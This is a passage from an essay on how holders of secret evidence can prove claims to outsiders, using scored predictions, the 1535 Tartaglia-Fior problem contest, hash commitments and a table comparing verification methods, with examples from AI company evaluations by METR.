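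The chemist should predict the same 20 results. If the chemist also gets 17 right, the colleague may understand batteries well and have no evidence that the chemist lacks. A much higher score for the colleague would suggest that the secret data contain something new.

Mathematicians in sixteenth-century Italy showed that they could solve equations without revealing how, by solving problems set by a rival. In 1535 Antonio Fior and Niccolò Tartaglia each set the other 30 problems. Tartaglia solved all of Fior's, most or all of which involved cubic equations, and kept his method secret. This was convincing because Fior had chosen the problems. Tartaglia later confided the method to Gerolamo Cardano, who published it in 1545 after learning that another mathematician had found it before Tartaglia.

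AI companies could predict more of their results in advance. In its 2025 review, METR recommended that Anthropic do this for its models' performance, which would help to calibrate expectations and reveal surprises. A company that has used an unreleased model should be able to forecast how the model will do on tests that outsiders run later. But a company can train a model for a particular test or delay a release, so the best results to predict are ones it knows something about but can't influence.

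Predictions are less useful for supporting warnings. If the predicted harm does not happen, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the warning prevented it or the holder of the evidence was wrong, as with the fake video that American officials described before the invasion of Ukraine. A sufficiently specific prediction can also reveal hazardous evidence that the holder meant to keep secret. A good record of predictions supports only claims about similar questions.

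Holders and reviewers can make up for some of these weaknesses by combining methods. METR, for example, could publish a hash of its unredacted assessment of Anthropic. If Anthropic later released the text, readers could confirm that nobody had changed it and compare METR's predictions with what happened.

| Premise | Cleared reviewer | Hash commitment | Zero-knowledge proof | Scored predictions |
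|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence: the holder has the evidence | Yes | Only that a document existed by a certain date | Yes, for the exact statement proved | Indirectly, if the holder clearly beats chance |
| Correct reading: it supports the conclusion | Partly, given enough time and skill | No | Yes for the statement, but not for what people infer from it | Yes, for similar questions |
| Candour: the holder reports it honestly | Partly, by comparing public and private versions | Only by preventing later changes | Yes, for the statement | Partly, because false forecasts lower the score |
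| Completeness: nothing important is missing | Only for what the holder shows the reviewer | Only if the holder opens every commitment | No | Partly, because ignoring contrary evidence lowers the score |
| Independence: outsiders have not already counted it | Only if the reviewer explains what the verdict rests on | Slightly, by showing what the holder wrote before others published | No | Partly, if outsiders answer the same questions |
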